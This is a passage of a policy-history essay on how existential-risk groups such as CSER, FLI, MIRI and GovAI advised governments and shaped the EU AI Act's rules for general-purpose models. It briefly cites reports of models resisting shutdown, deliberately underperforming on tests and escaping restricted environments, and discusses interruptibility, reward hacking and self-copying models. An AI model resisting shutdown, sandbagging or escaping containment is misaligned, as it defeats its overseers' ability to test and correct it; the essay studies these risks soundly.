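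Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. As far as she knows, Xi Jinping's explicit mention of *losing* control of AI was new. She still doubts that he has the same concern as Western safety researchers, who worry about AI systems with aims of their own.

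Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote only while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are near the frontier, Lu says, safety matters more at home, and China has to address the risks that others worry about if it wants to lead on global AI rules. If this explains the change, Chinese policy would probably have moved in the same direction without any workshops.

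The standards body's sources support the same conclusion. It cited industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming on tests and escaping from restricted environments, evidence that was not available in 2019. Beijing's interest in the subject also predated the joint centre. In the national plan of 2017, the government had already promised to study "robot alienation and safety supervision" with other countries.

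Zeng is the most plausible link between the early contacts and the later positions. He wrote the 2019 clause and now helps lead China's national AI safety institute, which was founded in February 2025. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador said people must be able to press a "stop button". In *Superintelligence development*, published in the state newspaper China Daily in February 2026, Zeng says that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe.

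But Zeng had drawn attention to AGI before the joint centre existed, and no published document connects his advice to Xi's speech or to the standards body's text. His Western contacts gave him colleagues and audiences abroad. If he influenced Chinese policy, his positions in Beijing probably helped him more than those contacts did.

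## What taking part cost

The people who worked on the workshops with Chinese scholars were also writing to parliaments, attending working groups and commenting on draft guidelines, all of which took time. This work could also make weak processes look respectable, damage relations with researchers who studied the harms of existing systems, or lead the organizations to play down their fears.

### How openly they described the danger

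In 2016 the existential-risk organizations were quite open with governments about superhuman AI. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his evidence to a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee inquiry that April, Price discussed AGI and superintelligence by name and quoted Alan Turing's expectation that machines would eventually "take control". He asked for a standing government body devoted explicitly to long-term issues, because he feared that more urgent ones would always take priority. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI told the same committee in May that expert surveys gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

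The White House asked for public comments on AI in the summer of 2016 and received 161 (White House, 2016). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from some of them. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote about "super-intelligent machines". Anthony Aguirre of FLI warned that people would come to depend on systems too complex to understand and would "cede control to them".

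The White House replied in its report on AI that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in some research on more advanced systems. This reasoning uses the bridging argument against the people who made it, since an official who accepts that work on present problems also prepares for future ones has an excuse to stop thinking about the future ones.

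Price did no better in London, where he wanted a long-term body. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* reports that the Commons committee instead called for a commission with a much broader remit, covering AI's social, ethical and legal implications.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was still direct about catastrophic risk in 2017. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), to which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield contributed, devoted one of its three sections to the possibility of catastrophe from future AI. Bostrom also testified to the committee. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, observed that he "didn't go into the risks" in person, although FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety.

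By 2019 the language varied much more. Avin and Belfield left AGI out of their comment to the AI HLEG, but Belfield also signed the UN paper that warned of catastrophe from misaligned machines. In June that year, GovAI and FLI advised NIST, the American standards agency, together with two Cambridge researchers and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. In *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), they wrote only that "increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks". The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), addressed to the European Commission, predicted that AI would become "more general" but described no particular danger.

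| Date | Asked by | Who replied | Name for advanced AI | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | House of Commons | Price | AGI, superintelligence | Machines taking control |
| May 2016 | House of Commons | Cotton-Barratt (FHI) | Human-level AI | Could be very good or very bad for humanity |
| 2016 | White House | FHI, FLI, MIRI | AGI, "high capability" systems | Systems pursuing the wrong goals or resisting interruption |
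| 2017 | House of Lords | Beard and others (CSER) | Future advances in AI | Catastrophe |
| Early 2019 | AI HLEG | Avin, Belfield (CSER) | None | Errors, attacks and misuse |
| Early 2019 | UN panel | CSER and GovAI | High-level machine intelligence | "Catastrophic damage" |
| June 2019 | NIST | GovAI, FLI and others | "Increasingly capable systems" | "Serious risks" |
| June 2020 | European Commission | Belfield and others | "Advanced systems" | Systems that are hard to understand and control |
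| June 2020 | European Commission | GovAI | Systems with general capabilities | "Potentially catastrophic risks", such as at nuclear plants |
| 2020 | European Commission | FLI | More advanced AI systems | "Lack of human control" |

None of these descriptions mentions human extinction. The White House did mention it in its own report, summarizing the fear of losing control as humans being "extinct at worst".

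One explanation is that the organizations kept quiet about existential risk for tactical reasons. Avin and Belfield told the AI HLEG that CSER studied "the security implications of emerging technologies". But when a parliamentary inquiry asked what "extreme risk" meant, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues described CSER in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* as dedicated to risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse".

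CSER's name, which contains the words "existential risk", was also missing from two documents its staff worked on. The NIST comment listed Ó hÉigeartaigh and Belfield under CFI, CSER's sister centre at Cambridge. In their response to the European Commission, published on 15 June 2020, Belfield and colleagues mentioned the University of Cambridge and CFI but not CSER. FLI's open letter, published the day before, listed Belfield under CSER.

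The other explanation for the change in language after 2017 is that the researchers were answering different questions. The chair of the Commons committee began by asking how close AGI was, so Cotton-Barratt told her. NIST asked about technical standards, and the Commission asked about rules for high-risk products. The change partly follows the shift from open-ended inquiries to consultations on particular rules, because officials drafting a rule on something like record-keeping have little use for a discussion of superintelligence.

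The questions explain most of the table, but not the AI HLEG comment, since that group had specifically invited views on long-term risk. Tactics seem a better explanation for that comment, though neither author has said so. The missing name is weaker evidence, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone did work at CFI.

The organizations also adopted their audiences' priorities. GovAI and FLI belonged to a circle that had warned against talk of an AI race, yet in their comment to NIST, they welcomed a chance to "regain U.S. leadership" in standards and promised benefits for American companies abroad. They defined leadership as support for sound standards and a global market in trustworthy AI, which is more cooperative than the phrase suggests, but an official could quote the phrase without the definition.

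It is hard to establish what the organizations lost by softening their language, because bluntness had achieved so little in 2016. The most likely loss was to the public record. Someone reading only the European submissions of 2020 would not learn that several of their authors worked at institutes founded to prevent extinction. The Centre for the Governance of AI's submission mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, in the title of a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

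After a cautious phase, the Future of Life Institute became more direct in its comments to NIST on managing AI risk. Citing the Asilomar Principles, the institute said it was "imperative" for the agency to cover "catastrophic and existential risks".

### Time and money

The organizations did not publish how many hours they spent on these bodies. Reports from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) list its activities, and its donors mostly funded the centre as a whole or particular projects. In 2020 CSER reported recruiting for three posts on A Science of Global Risk, a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, so at least some of its growth was in other work.

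The submissions were short. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy refused to consider responses of more than 2,000 words. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) limited submissions to six sides of A4. Authors also reused material, as Avin and Belfield did with their earlier report on malicious use.

A rough estimate is possible for the four researchers who did most of CSER's AI policy work. Between September 2017 and June 2020, they contributed to five of the submissions in the table: those to the Lords, the AI HLEG, the UN, NIST and the Commission. Belfield worked on all five, Ó hÉigeartaigh on four, Avin on two and Whittlestone on one, which makes 12 contributions. Suppose that each took between one and three weeks:

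12 contributions × 1 to 3 weeks = 12 to 36 weeks of work

Four people working 45 weeks a year would have had about 495 weeks in that period, so the writing took roughly 2 to 7 per cent of their time, and 4 to 12 per cent of Belfield's. At an assumed £100,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads, it would have cost between £27,000 and £80,000 in total, well under 1 per cent of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI.

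The number of weeks per contribution is a guess, and the estimate leaves out meetings, travel and follow-up. For example, six weeks after their NIST comment, the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity followed up with *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). The form required exact replacement text for each change. They requested, among other things, an appendix showing which organizations were developing which standards.

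If such work took four times as long as writing the submissions, the total would rise to between 12 and 36 per cent of the four researchers' time. That would be a serious commitment for a small team, though minor for the field. Nothing suggests that more than a few of FHI's 40 or so staff worked regularly with these bodies. FLI's conference at Asilomar probably cost much more than any written comment. Tallinn held his AI HLEG seat personally, so its meetings may not have taken any CSER or FLI staff time.

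The organizations saved effort by sharing text. In 2020 both the Future of Life Institute and Belfield's group told the Commission that a professional's legal duties should be "reciprocated by the responsible agent making use of the AI system" when software takes over the job. Both also recommended several risk levels instead of two, and cited the same German proposal and European medical device rules.

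This was efficient, but the Commission received what looked like independent support for an idea that had probably come from one draft. There was duplication in Britain too. According to Beard, CSER and CFI each sent evidence to the Lords, and CSER staff helped with CFI's.

### Respectability

Campaigners worried that independent members gave companies cover for ethics washing. The existential-risk organizations faced this problem in PAI and the AI HLEG. Submitting comments could also lend the organizations' support to a process or an argument they did not control.

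In his reply to the White House for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Ryan Hagemann quoted FLI's view that the way to keep technology safe was to speed up the growth of wisdom by supporting safety research, "not to impede" the growth of technology. He used this to argue that government should educate consumers and work with industry without "endangering ongoing developments", and he dismissed "fanciful doomsday scenarios". Although FLI feared catastrophe, Hagemann used its words to support leaving AI developers largely alone.

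MIRI was similarly generous about the White House's own report, calling it "very promising" and its policies on AGI "reasonable", even though officials had said that AGI should hardly affect policy. MIRI was pleased to see the government discuss AGI seriously at all, and a small research group had little to gain from attacking it. But an official who wanted to do no more about AGI could have cited MIRI's praise.

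The NIST comment of June 2019 is a clearer endorsement. GovAI, FLI and their partners urged NIST to use standards to put the OECD principles into practice, two weeks after governments had adopted them. They also recommended the AI HLEG's checklist as a starting point. The comment helped two European-based texts, with their useful provisions on robustness and human oversight, gain attention in Washington. It also treated them as a good basis for American policy, even though neither mentioned AGI, the organizations' main concern.

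There is no sign that any government relied on these endorsements to avoid doing more. A comment also commits an organization to less than membership does, and the organizations often used their comments to ask for stricter rules. Giving written advice probably harmed their credibility only a little. Membership in PAI harmed it more, since members' names stayed on the list whether or not they agreed with what the staff published.

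### Relations with researchers on fairness and rights

In the written record, the existential-risk organizations moved towards other people's concerns. The first section of CSER's evidence to the Lords was about how the benefits of AI would be shared and who would gain least. The NIST comment called for standards to reduce bias in public services and criminal justice, and for officials to explain automated decisions to the people affected.

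By June 2020 Belfield and his co-authors were also writing about predictive policing, migration control and "ghost work", the badly paid human labour behind some products sold as AI. They supported a moratorium on face recognition in public places and wanted "affected communities" to have a meaningful part in governing AI. A digital-rights group could have made the same demands, but Belfield and his co-authors weren't making them only as a courtesy, because the demands also fitted their case for independent testing.

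Organizations could write about bias without working with the people who study it. The partners on the NIST comment were FLI, GovAI, a cybersecurity centre and researchers from CFI, with no civil-rights or digital-rights organization among them. The two communities could agree in writing without having to decide what a committee should do first.

When they did share a platform, it could be awkward. In 2017 a parliamentary meeting on making AI safe brought together Avin, Bostrom, the former White House official Edward Felten and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Martin Rees of CSER chaired it. Bryson (2018) wrote that Bostrom "was gifted the slot after mine", and listed two things she "would have corrected about his talk" if she had spoken after him.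 This is a single irritated remark about one evening, but it shows that appearing on the same panel did not bring the speakers together.

The AI HLEG provides stronger but mixed evidence. If the reported threats to resign over long-term risk are true, serving on the same committee turned a difference in priorities into a confrontation. But Metzinger defended both the passage on long-term risk and the red lines, which suggests that people with near-term and long-term concerns had a common interest in a stricter text.

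The two sides could coexist without much contact. In 2016, for example, Richard Moyes of the weapons campaign group Article 36 gave evidence to the Commons beside Cotton-Barratt. Moyes thought it important that people debate general AI but called his own work on weapons "quite a separate issue". He wanted "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and explained that control weakens as a commander gives a weapon a wider area, a longer time and a broader category of targets. Someone worried about AGI could have used much of that analysis, but nothing in the session suggests that either man changed his plans.

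Shared committees therefore seem to have brought the organizations' demands closer together but to have had little effect on personal relations. The sharper public attacks on longtermism came later, when extinction risk had become a major political issue, and the committees are unlikely to have caused them. Those attacks did not rule out cooperation. In October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, published a joint letter calling for American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

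### The case for other work

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, made the clearest contemporary argument for putting effort elsewhere. In his reply to the White House, he recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and the technology could do a great deal of good. He wanted the effort to go into "interdisciplinary technical research" on safety and control.

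His colleague Critch explained why such research could not wait. Machine-learning researchers often learned by building something and seeing what happened. That works for a system that can fail harmlessly, but a superintelligent machine might get around its designers' precautions the first time they ran it. The designers would need a theory of its behavior before then, and theories take years to develop. Critch also wanted researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break their own systems.

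Bostrom gave the White House four research topics that he considered ready to start:

- *Scalable oversight*: keeping a system's behaviour on track when people can give it little or no feedback.
- *Interruptibility*: removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- *Reward hacking*: preventing a system from satisfying the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
- *Value learning*: working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not fully rational.

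Technical research also had wider support than warnings about AGI. Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but he wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Google's research laboratory X endorsed a similar list of problems, including reward hacking and oversight. So an organization could work on its main concern with people who did not share its fears, without negotiating over a sentence about AGI.

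However, Soares was advising a government on policy, not telling other organizations to stay off committees. MIRI was the organization most committed to technical work, but it still thought some participation worthwhile. It sent the White House more than one response, and its chief operating officer was co-chairing the IEEE's committee on superintelligence that year.

The case for working inside AI companies rests more on what people did than on what they published at the time. Krakovna of FLI and, later, Dafoe of GovAI went to work at DeepMind. A safety researcher at a laboratory can test a system before its release, while a member of PAI had to hope a company would follow a recommendation. But employees can lose influence when the company changes direction, and they may not be free to call for laws their employer opposes.

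Campaigners had a different reason to avoid advisory bodies. Moyes's group concentrated on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because states could use it to regulate or prohibit a weapon. Access Now left PAI for a similar reason. By this reasoning, an organization should choose a forum that can make binding rules, and most of the bodies that wrote AI principles could not.

Supporters of taking part could reply that policy work and technical research help each other. The NIST comment, for example, proposed that developers declare which side effects they had considered, an idea based on research by Krakovna. The research gave the comment more to propose, and the comment made more officials aware of the research. Advice to governments could also bring in money for technical work. Aguirre asked the White House for more funding for several safety agendas, including MIRI's, and the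 White House report did recommend investing in research on the long-term challenges of AI. Moving even one sizeable research budget would have justified a few weeks of writing.

Cotton-Barratt gave a further reason to speak to legislators early. He told the Commons that it was "too early" for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions, and that legislators shouldn't try to produce them. But he thought rules could be hard to change once in place, so legislators should ask whether new rules would still work if AI became much more powerful, which technical researchers could not do for them after the rules had passed.

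The argument that the field could both take part and keep up its research is strongest for brief submissions that drew on finished work. It is weaker for standing bodies, where a researcher might attend meetings for a year before anyone agreed on a project. CSER had only a few people who could do this work, and the time they spent on it came out of their own research. They had to choose between the two, even if the field as a whole could do both.

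## Whether later gains can be traced to this work

In 2023 several governments took up existential risk from AI. Ursula von der Leyen raised human extinction in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament, and Britain brought governments together at Bletchley Park to discuss the most advanced systems. If the earlier committee work helped bring this about, it was well worth the staff time. But the release of ChatGPT and a series of warnings from famous scientists came between that work and the governments' response, and they may explain the change better.

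### What counts as evidence of influence

Political scientists often study such questions by process tracing. They set out the steps by which a cause would have produced a result, look for evidence of each step, and do the same for rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four ways a piece of evidence can test an explanation. The examples below apply these tests to the claim that an organization influenced a law.

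| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The organization asked for a rule, and a similar one appeared later |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | The advice reached the drafters before they wrote the rule |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A drafter's private note credits the advice |
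| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A full record shows who proposed each sentence and why the others agreed |

A similar idea appearing later is usually only a straw in the wind, because other people may have had the idea too. Later work on process tracing expresses this with probabilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was influence ÷ chance of it if there was none)

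Bostrom's wording in the Asilomar Principles is much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the UN's scientific panel and the one CSER and GovAI proposed, because distinctive wording is much less likely to appear without influence. An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that an organization influenced a law. Finding a clause it wanted, which had a 90 per cent chance of appearing with its influence and a 60 per cent chance without, should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. Finding an odd phrase of the organization's instead, with a 30 per cent chance of appearing under its influence and 1 per cent otherwise, should raise the estimate from 20 to about 88 per cent.

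Process tracing can also miss influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that private lobbying often leaves no record, so researchers may mistake missing evidence for a lack of influence. Comparing a group's demands with the outcome, by contrast, tends to overstate influence. Participants' own accounts can be unreliable too, since lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to please their members and officials like to appear independent. Dür recommends combining methods, for example by comparing a group's own account with other participants' accounts and the researcher's analysis.

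### From the seven requirements to the 2021 proposal

The EU's AI Act is the best case for such a test because several drafts are public. The Commission department that ran the AI HLEG, DG Connect, also proposed the Act, so the link between the two is close. As Smuha lists them, the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI were:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
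3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

In April 2021 the Commission proposed legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), producers would have to build in human oversight, manage risks, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure against attack. Much of this matches the group's first two requirements. The proposal covered societal wellbeing less well, and both FLI and a group of researchers from CSER and CFI asked the Commission to make companies assess harm to society as well as to individuals.

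The AI HLEG's influence on the law through its guidelines is an achievement, but the existential-risk organizations can claim little credit for it. CSER's clearest success in the guidelines was the passage on red teams, but the security article in the Commission's proposal mentioned several kinds of attack and left red teams out. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) asked for them again on behalf of the Cambridge researchers in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*.

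The proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate and program. It classified each system by its "intended purpose", which works for a program that screens job applicants but not for a model with thousands of possible uses. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) says the gap arose because most AI systems then had narrow uses and few people outside the field knew much about the technology.

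In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, Belfield and his co-authors used the official consultation to ask the Commission to cover suppliers of multi-purpose AI components. The Commission did not act on the request. The organizations' earlier contacts with the Commission may have had other effects, but they did not get general-purpose AI into the first draft.

### Lobbying before ChatGPT

FLI hired its first two EU staff in 2021. One of them, the former Dutch diplomat Mark Brakel, joined in May, a month after the proposal came out. In *AMA*, an online question session in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said they had chosen the Act because it was the first AI law by a major regulator and could set a pattern for others. Their main difficulty was that very few people worked on the issues they cared about.

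The gap was one of their first targets. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gives the example of an AI system that the proposal would regulate when it assessed students, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials. Clarke and colleagues raised a related problem that August. If a company adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 to help with legal decisions, it was unclear whether OpenAI or that company had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market.

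FLI described its ten recommendations for the Act as building on the Asilomar Principles. The connection is loose, since none of the 23 principles deals with how to regulate a single system with many uses. The principles were more useful as a credential, and Brakel and Uuk mentioned them when introducing FLI.

The first change was a setback. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council (where national governments negotiate EU laws), proposed that AI systems should not face any requirements just for being general-purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) treats this as an exemption. A forum post, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, was more hopeful because regulating general AI was now "on the table". Both readings are fair, since the proposal contained an exemption but also gave governments a clause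 on general-purpose AI to debate.

After taking over the presidency, France reversed the exemption in May 2022. Its text would give developers of general-purpose systems their own duties if others might put those systems to high-risk uses. Jones (2022) announced in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that France had backed a "major FLI position".

There is decent evidence that FLI helped. It had been asking for the change since August 2021, and its staff had been in contact with France. In March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, asked a European Parliament hearing to apply the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to general-purpose AI. Two months later, the French text applied that article to general-purpose AI and added risk management.

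But the evidence has gaps. The article Tegmark cited was already in the proposal for high-risk systems, so extending it was an obvious solution. Jones mentions a Future of Life Institute (FLI) workshop held just before the French text came out, but it was for parliamentary assistants, who did not write the Council's text. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommends wording for articles 4a, 4b and 4c, the same numbers France used. The shared numbering would be strong evidence of influence if the paper came first, but it is dated only May 2022, and FLI may have been proposing amendments to the French text.

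Others also made the argument. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that most of the experts at the hearing agreed. Catelijne Muller compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose maker remains responsible even without knowing every use. Andrea Renda said the Act assumed one system, one risk and one user. Both had been members of the AI HLEG, so some advocates for the change did come from that group, though neither came from an existential-risk organization. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a legal opinion that month criticizing the Slovenian approach, according to *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (Open Future, 2022).

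Outside testimony supports a moderate claim for FLI. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the European Parliament, called FLI's staff pragmatic and said they raised "a lot of good points", according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article. He also thought they worried too much about technology. He had no obvious reason to flatter them, but he didn't credit them with any particular clause.

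FLI also gained allies. In October 2022 it published a letter in which ten civil-society groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems. In April 2023, AI Now Institute researchers and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of longtermism, made a similar demand. Proponents of the bridging argument had promised this cooperation between people with near-term and long-term concerns. It came about through a draft law with consequences for both, and Access Now had already left PAI by then.

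### What ChatGPT changed

France had already proposed duties for general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the subject entered the negotiations. It better explains how ambitious the rules became. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), FLI's own lobbyist argues that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore".

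| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian text | Exempt unless someone puts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French text | Some duties if others may put it to high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate, tiered rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for all developers, stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" |

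The final months also show that a government's earlier support can be unreliable. France joined Germany and Italy in resisting rules for foundation models, largely to protect two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If FLI had helped to persuade France in 2022, the effect did not last once France had a company to defend. FLI responded with a public campaign, *Save the EU AI Act*, and continued to lobby. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2023) in October that he saw no scenario in which the rules disappeared.

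*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely through other products, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society. The paper groups the Act's examples under four headings: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and discrimination.

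The Act does not mention extinction, an omission welcomed by CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank hostile to longtermism. It does mention loss of control. In recital 110, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, legislators referred to models that escape their makers' intentions, copy themselves or train other models. This is close to Asilomar's principle on self-improving AI, but legislators attributed the concern to "international approaches", which points more to the diplomacy of 2023 than to the Asilomar principles of 2017.

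The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold is more likely to have been modelled on an American executive order, which set one of 10<sup>26</sup> less than six weeks before the EU deal, than on the work of Cambridge researchers. In 2020 and again in 2021, they asked for developers to record the computing power they used, but they did not propose a threshold that would trigger stricter rules.

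The AI HLEG contributed a good deal to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the existential-risk organizations' work in 2018 and 2019 contributed very little to those for general-purpose models. FLI's later lobbying probably helped to get those models into the text before most politicians had heard of them. The release of ChatGPT was then the main reason that a modest extension of the high-risk duties became a separate set of rules. The EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose AI after ChatGPT if FLI had not lobbied, though legislators would have had less to build on. Without ChatGPT, the rules might have remained close to the French text, or companies might have had them removed.

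### The rules in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw one, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, protect them against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

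Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, to which PAI contributed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and weakened the code. If so, the pattern from the AI HLEG continued even after AI rules became law.

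The threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A threshold that catches too many models would leave regulators less attention for each one. Clarke and colleagues had asked in 2021 for fixed dates for reviewing parts of the law, because regulators often update such lists too slowly.

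### People who moved

The organizations may also have had influence through former staff. Several went on to important jobs:

- Allan Dafoe left GovAI for a senior post at DeepMind.
- Miles Brundage, the first-named author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went from FHI to OpenAI in 2018 and later led its policy research.
- Jade Leung went from GovAI to OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.
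- Jess Whittlestone, who had worked with both Cambridge centres, went to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Research reputation explains most of these moves better than committee work does. Brundage had just written a major report with people from OpenAI when he joined the company. Dafoe was known for GovAI's research agenda, and neither he nor Leung sat on the AI HLEG or the OECD's first expert group. FHI and DeepMind both belonged to PAI, so meetings there may have helped Dafoe, but researchers at the two institutions had also written papers together. Whittlestone is the most likely of the group to have been helped by advisory work, since much of her research was about AI policy and she often presented it to officials.

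Checking dates can rule out some links between this work and later gains. Jason Matheny later worked on AI policy in the White House, but the principles and expert groups of 2016–2020 can't have started his government career. He had studied existential risk at FHI, and in 2015 he was already running IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies.

Risto Uuk moved in the opposite direction, researching trustworthy AI for the European Commission before he joined FLI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*. He later became a member of the Estonian government's AI advisory board. FLI therefore gained a lobbyist with experience of the Commission's early work on AI, which may have mattered more to the Act than anything FLI wrote to the Commission in 2020.

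MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that many officials in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has produced many of the field's donors. It also reports that a focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there. The organizations' ideas could plausibly have reached the office this way, but a link to a movement with thousands of members doesn't establish that an official worked at FHI or CSER, let alone that a committee seat led to the job.

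### Why governments listened in 2023

The strongest rival explanation is that AI became much more capable. Governments had heard about loss of control before and done little, as the White House's response in 2016 showed. Many officials did act when they heard similar arguments in 2023, when anyone could try a system that wrote essays and computer programs.

Leading scientists also had a more direct effect than the committees. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit founded the year before, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Von der Leyen read the sentence out in her speech that September. Her use of the exact wording shows that the statement influenced the speech,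 and no comparable evidence connects the speech to the AI HLEG's footnote on AGI.

The earlier work could still have influenced the scientists. Bengio and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both signed the Asilomar Principles. But Bengio has said that ChatGPT changed his view of the danger, and Hassabis had worried about it since before FLI existed. The organizations did contribute, though mainly through research. Their books and papers had made the argument familiar, so scientists who grew alarmed in 2023 did not have to invent it.

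### FLI's turn to public pressure

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 it went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A year later it held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. These campaigns addressed voters and the press as well as officials, and they asked for things that companies in PAI would never have agreed to recommend.

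The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost faith in voluntary restraint, if it had ever had much. Its *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) warned that trusting companies to "self-police" would not protect Europeans, and asked for a new EU agency to enforce the law. But this doesn't amount to an admission that its earlier strategy had failed. FLI had campaigned publicly against autonomous weapons long before, and it kept working with official bodies. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions its staff's work in OECD expert groups and still presents FLI as a UN champion.

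A better explanation is that FLI thought private advice was not enough to win its new demands. An adviser can suggest better wording for an article on cybersecurity, but a good consultation response is unlikely to persuade a government to stop its leading companies from building superintelligence. The danger also seemed closer, and the public was more willing to listen after ChatGPT. FLI might have made the same change even if its earlier advice had worked well.

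### How the organizations judge themselves

The organizations assess their own influence more confidently than the evidence allows, and their assessments are mostly about access or later lobbying. CSER took some credit for the EU guidelines without identifying a passage that had changed. Anders Sandberg recorded that FHI researchers were invited to speak to Parliament, but not what politicians did with the advice.

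FLI makes the boldest claim. It told the French hosts of the 2025 summit that the AI Act covered general-purpose AI "thanks in large part" to advocacy by FLI and its civil-society partners. A year later, Uuk gave a more careful account, saying that FLI "and other stakeholders" spotted the gap early and crediting ChatGPT with the political urgency. His version is more believable because he shares the credit despite having an interest in defending both the law and his part in it.

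Brakel and Uuk also acknowledged the limits of their work when they took questions in 2022. They said many European officials and academics probably still gave little thought to AI's longer-term effects, or thought it unreasonable to focus on them yet. They were speaking almost three years after the AI HLEG finished its guidelines and ten months before ChatGPT was released.
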